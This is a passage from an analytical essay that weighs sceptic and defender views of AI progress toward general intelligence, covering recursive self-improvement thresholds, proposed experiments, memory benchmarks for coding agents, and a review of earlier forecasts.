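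Attention cost and the representation of code as a flat sequence of tokens explain little of this, since the agents had money left and their code worked. Memory may have played some part, because the agents drifted from their instructions over the six days, which can happen as a context fills up or after compaction. But forgetting doesn't explain why an agent would drop its best idea after five hours.

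Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and found nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or harness. They haven't yet published results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

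Agents may therefore help most with improvements that need little judgment. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. It lists Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao among those who have observed that AI contributes to research on its own but picks only the low-hanging fruit.

The contest to speed up the training of a small language model, which METR used for its expenditure horizon, illustrates the difficulty. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, which works out at about 4.4% each. METR's agents started near the end of that series, and the best of them gained about 1.5%. Human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so people are also slow to find the harder improvements.

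### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Even modest help could matter if each improved model makes the next improvement easier. People often call this recursive self-improvement. In a note published by METR (2026), two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* point out that some people use the term for any feedback and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. The economists instead ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

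Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. By one estimate, developers need a third as much computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the last quantity at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

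Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If AI made no difference to their productivity in February 2025, that is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Self-sustaining acceleration would have needed roughly a tenfold gain over the same period.

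The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own impressions and engineering is only one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. On these numbers, the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

However, the result is sensitive to both of its main inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's engineers. The average also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine or ten of the 16 points, the current rate would already be at the 15% threshold. The economists think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near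 future.

The speed of progress alone can't show whether AI self-improvement will compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to describe how much further improvement each improvement produces. If each improvement leads to another half its size, the total effect approaches twice the original. If each leads to a slightly larger one, the effects compound. Growth can be slow at first even when the number is above one, and it can be fast when the number is below one if companies keep adding researchers and chips.

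Bottlenecks can also stop an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and agents can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, but further work on it can save at most another 5% of the original total. Experiments may be such a bottleneck, because they took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and even a clever agent has to wait for their results.

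Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce general intelligence. The condition for such a loop doesn't include broad capabilities, so agents could keep getting better at optimising algorithms and passing benchmarks while progress on contracts or restaurants stayed slow. But narrow progress can also lead to broader capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers how models can learn from few examples and update their weights during use. That discovery would fix the memory fault that Patel considers most important.

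### How soon a new design might arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that sceptics should worry even if AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, which he accepts for the sake of argument. LeCun, as Alexander describes him, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, while Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else.

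Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will on average last about another a years. A common version of the rule gives the chance that no equally large advance arrives within the next t years:

P(none within t years) = a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally large advance is one half within nine years and one quarter within three. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance of it arriving within about five years is one quarter. Believers in language models expect AGI on a similar schedule, so he concludes that needing a new design is no reason to think AGI is far off.

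The formula's answer varies greatly with the advance chosen as the starting point. Neural networks date from the 1950s, so it gives a one-quarter chance of another advance of that size within about 23 years. Alexander thinks that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. But the formula gives only the chance of some large advance, and the first one to arrive may not supply what is missing. It also uses no information about AI except a single date. The estimate is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a new design is decades away, but it is weak evidence that one is near.

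He adds that companies will switch quickly if scaling stops working, since they already have the computing power and a stock of rival ideas. The point about computing power is convincing. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, largely because companies had to scale up, and they wouldn't have to do that again. But a quick switch also depends on one of their existing ideas being good enough.

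Forecasts of the indirect route vary widely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In October, the newsletter *AI #190* described expected dates for recursive self-improvement as still getting earlier and moving into 2027.

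None of these is a forecast of general intelligence as defined above. A system that can build its successor has to be excellent at AI research, but both it and its successor might still be unable to run a restaurant.

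## Tests that would tell the two views apart

Checking a forecast of general intelligence may take years. Researchers can check the sceptic's premises about compute, memory and code structure sooner, because those premises imply particular results in experiments on today's agents.

A higher score on an ordinary benchmark is seldom enough to tell the two views apart. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a score on a set of bugs measures whether an agent can fix them now, not whether work on one bug makes it better at a later one. The table lists five experiments for which the two sides should predict different results. A "sceptic" here thinks the alleged faults are lasting limits, and a "defender" thinks engineers can remove or bypass them.

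| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Sceptic expects | Defender expects | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fix in larger and larger repositories | Amount of surrounding code | Bug, files to change, model, budget | Success falls as the code grows | Success hardly changes, because search finds the same files | Larger projects are also more tangled |
| A long series of tasks in one unfamiliar repository | Whether the agent keeps its memory | Tasks, their order, model | A new engineer improves much more than the agent | With memory, the agent improves about as much as the engineer | Notes or the web may contain the answers |
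| The same agent with and without explicit code structure | Access to syntax trees, call graphs or a language server | Model, tasks, token budget | A large gain that persists in newer models | A small gain that shrinks as models improve | The tool may help by shortening what the agent reads |
| Cost per completed task as tasks lengthen | Task length in human time | Success rate and quality | Cost grows much faster than length | Cost grows roughly with length and falls every year | Prices differ from the provider's costs |
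| Transfer to work with no automatic check | Whether a program can check the result | Model, budget, human time per task | Scores rise only where a program can check | Both kinds of score rise, perhaps with a delay | Graders disagree and may recognise AI writing |

The repository test would need two versions, one that adds unrelated code around the bug and one that adds code with similar names and real links to the bug. Earlier experiments added filler to a single prompt, but an agent that searches for refreshToken never opens unrelated filler. If the agent succeeds in the first version and fails in the second, its problem is telling relevant code from irrelevant code, not the size of the project.

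A large gain from explicit structure would only partly support the sceptic's argument. It would show that models miss something when they read code as flat tokens, but also that an ordinary tool supplies it. The whole argument holds only if agents keep making structural mistakes even with the tool.

The cost test depends on how fast cost rises with length. Suppose that a task of L hours costs c × Lᵏ with an agent and w × L with a person. If k is above 1, the person becomes cheaper beyond

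L = (w/c)^(1/(k−1))

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an agent costs $2 for a one-hour task. With k = 2, the person is cheaper for tasks longer than 50 hours, and halving the agent's price moves that point to 100 hours. With k = 1.5 and the original price, the point is 2,500 hours, more than a working year. Both values of k imply a ceiling, but at k = 1.5 few employers would reach it. The agent's cost has to include failed attempts and the time people spend checking its work.

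### Do agents improve over a series of tasks?

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the memory test. An early one, *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), arranges the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into one sequence per project, ordered by date and then from easy to hard. If later tasks are harder, an agent can learn and still score lower, so the comparison also needs runs without memory on the same tasks. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) also tests whether agents reuse experience from related tasks.

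*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without memory for 12 pairings of a model and a memory method. The coding part has 19 real bugs, nine from the Python project tablib and then ten from another, tenacity. The agent starts each bug from the project's own code at that date, so mistakes in its earlier fixes don't affect the code. It earns up to one point for solving a bug, with more for using fewer steps, and nothing for failing.

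Carrying over experience changed the total by between −1.55 and +2.98 points out of 19, and eight of the 12 pairings gained. The best was GPT-5.4 with Mem0, a system that extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones. But Asawa and colleagues ran each pairing five times with memory (once for Codex) and only once without, so their margins of error leave out chance variation in the runs without memory. With GPT-5.4, the runs without memory scored from 8.1 to 10.0 points depending on the software around the model, and many of the gains are smaller than that spread.

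The same models gained much more when answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. Claude Code rose from 8.2 to 22.1 points. It could evidently use remembered facts, so the small gains on code may mean that a quick search could find most of what was worth remembering in these two projects. Across all six subjects in the benchmark, keeping the full history did better than most dedicated memory systems.

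*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's mistakes accumulate over a chain of related bugs. It has 100 chains from 54 Python projects, nearly all with three bugs each. Seven models fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when given correct repairs for the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own edits. For GPT-5.5, success on the third bug fell from 75.9% to 28.2%. Letting the models keep their conversation history raised the average only to 36.9%. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%.

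Most of the damage the researchers could trace came from earlier repairs that changed too little. Blaming the agents for some of it may be unfair. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, a later test may rely on changes that the earlier bug report never requested, so a careful person who fixed only what the report described would fail it too.

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of memory. It links 555 tasks to 4,869 earlier ones from the same projects and labels how much each earlier task should help. The experiments used 344 of the 555 tasks, with Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent worked through the earlier tasks in date order. The researchers then froze its memory and gave it the target task three times.

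They took two precautions that any such test needs. First, they blocked the websites where the answers can be found. With open web access and no memory, the agent solved 93.3% of the tasks, compared with 73.2% when those sites were blocked. Second, they repeated the runs without memory. They had picked 133 hard tasks because the agent failed each at least twice in three attempts, a success rate of at most a third. In fresh attempts without memory, it solved 35.3%. If they had compared the memory runs with the original attempts, they would have credited memory with an improvement that came from chance.

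| Benchmark | Score | Without experience | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues, coding part | Points out of 19, average of 12 pairings | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Jin and colleagues | Bugs fixed on top of the agent's own edits | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, 133 hard tasks | Tasks solved, average of five memory systems | 35.3% | 39.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 easy tasks | Tasks solved, average of five memory systems | 94.0% | 94.9% |

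The last two rows cover only memories of related tasks. Adding unrelated ones lowered the averages to 38.8% on hard tasks and 93.5% on easy tasks, where the agent did slightly worse than with no memory. The best single result on the hard tasks was 42.6%. Memory helped some attempts succeed but caused others to fail. These failures often happened because the agent copied an old solution into the wrong part of the program without checking that it fitted.

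The agent needed about 34% fewer steps with the complete records of its earlier work than with no memory, and 29% to 35% fewer than with the five systems' condensed memories. Chen and colleagues suggest that the records preserve failed attempts and test results that summaries drop. Experience can therefore make an agent quicker even when it solves few additional tasks.

In these tests, agents improve a little with experience, but less than a sceptic like Patel would demand. None of the benchmarks tests people, so they don't show whether a programmer would have improved more from the same few bugs.

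### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the statistical constants. Suppose researchers take 300 tasks from a private project and order them by date. The first 100 provide experience, and only the last 200 are scored. Each task starts from the project's real code, and people have two hours to complete it. An agent attempts each scored task twice, once with its memory of all the earlier work and once with that memory erased. Each scored task is also attempted by an engineer who has worked through the first 100 and by an engineer who is new to the project.

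| | No experience of the project | Experience of the project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Agent, if the sceptic is right | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Agent, if the defender is right | 50% | 67% | 17 points |

The number of tasks needed depends on the gain g and on the share s of tasks where the two attempts have different outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

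n = 7.85 × (s − g²) / g²

If the outcomes differ on 30% of tasks, detecting a gain of 20 percentage points takes 51 tasks, a 10-point gain takes 228, and a 5-point gain takes 934. With 19 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way, too wide to tell the two views apart.

With 200 tasks, the agent's gain would be 18 points smaller than the engineers' in the sceptic's result and 3 points smaller in the defender's. The margin of error would be about 10 points in both cases, so the test could detect the first difference but not the second. If the agent gained 10 points, the question would remain open.

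The human half would be expensive. A newcomer is no longer new after a few tasks, so if each does two, the researchers would need 100 newcomers. The experienced engineers would each need 200 hours, or five working weeks, just to finish the first 100 tasks. With only a few experienced engineers, differences between them would add uncertainty that the formula doesn't include.

Even a result that clearly favoured the sceptic would count only against the memory system the researchers tested. If a copy of the model trained on the first 100 tasks improved as much as the engineers, the weakness would be in the notes, not the approach.

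### How earlier predictions have fared

Both sides have also made predictions for specific dates. In *A Bear Case*, a forum post from March 2025, Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI.

| Claim in March 2025 | Evidence since then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | The hardest tier, added in July 2025, held out until September 2026 | Right about the result, too early for the hardest tier |
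| Reinforcement learning won't generalise much beyond work that is easy to check | METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding | Holding up so far, but without a clean test |
| Software agents break down once a code base is complex enough | Agents ported the half-million lines of Bun | Wrong as a general rule, though a port with a full test suite is a favourable case |
| Game-playing agents get stuck in loops and escape only by accident | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | Out of date |
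| Language models will still be only tools in the 2030s | – | Open |

The FrontierMath dates come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which reports that the best score on that tier rose from about 5% to 97.6%, with the higher score measured on a corrected set of problems. Ruthenis also made an exception to his forecast, saying that the rest of his predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics. According to TNW, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, many with computer-checkable proofs. Ruthenis gave no criterion for "solved", so nobody can say whether the exception now applies.

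On the other side, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of its scenario *AI 2027* in early 2026. It judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after its publication would take about three years to arrive. The scenario's most disputed claims are about AI automating AI research in 2027 and later. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Without a definition of "meaningfully", both sides could claim to have been right.

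Gary Marcus gave himself a better grade in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, where he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. His claim that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" depends on how much reliability one demands. A fixed list of tasks should be easier to score, but he gives no exact count, writing that no system solved more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks, "or maybe any". As with *AI 2027*, Marcus scored his own predictions, and an outsider with the same list might reach a different total.

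### Why rising scores don't settle it

Ruthenis expected AI to beat FrontierMath and still expected language models to fall short of AGI. A result that both sides predicted is only weak evidence for either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defender had given AI a 90% chance of beating FrontierMath and a sceptic had given it 70%. After a success, someone who began undecided between them should move only to 56% in favour of the defender. If the two had instead given 80% and 10% to an agent learning a project as well as a new engineer does, a success would move that person to 89%.

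Sceptics can misuse this argument. Ruthenis predicted that later GPT models would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps", which lets him dismiss almost any score in advance. Readers asked what would change his mind, and one complained that his examples already amounted to AGI. Another defended him because people have often wrongly assumed that a task required general intelligence. But that reader conceded that such strict tests might give no warning until the last moment.

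A third reader suggested tests of abilities short of AGI. Models could play new games against average people, find and complete jobs on freelance websites, or enrol in a remote university and try to graduate. ARC-AGI-3 has since tested something close to the game-playing proposal. A METR researcher in the same discussion wanted to measure how models perform on the games and freelance work, but thought the degree would be much harder to test because it takes people years instead of hours.
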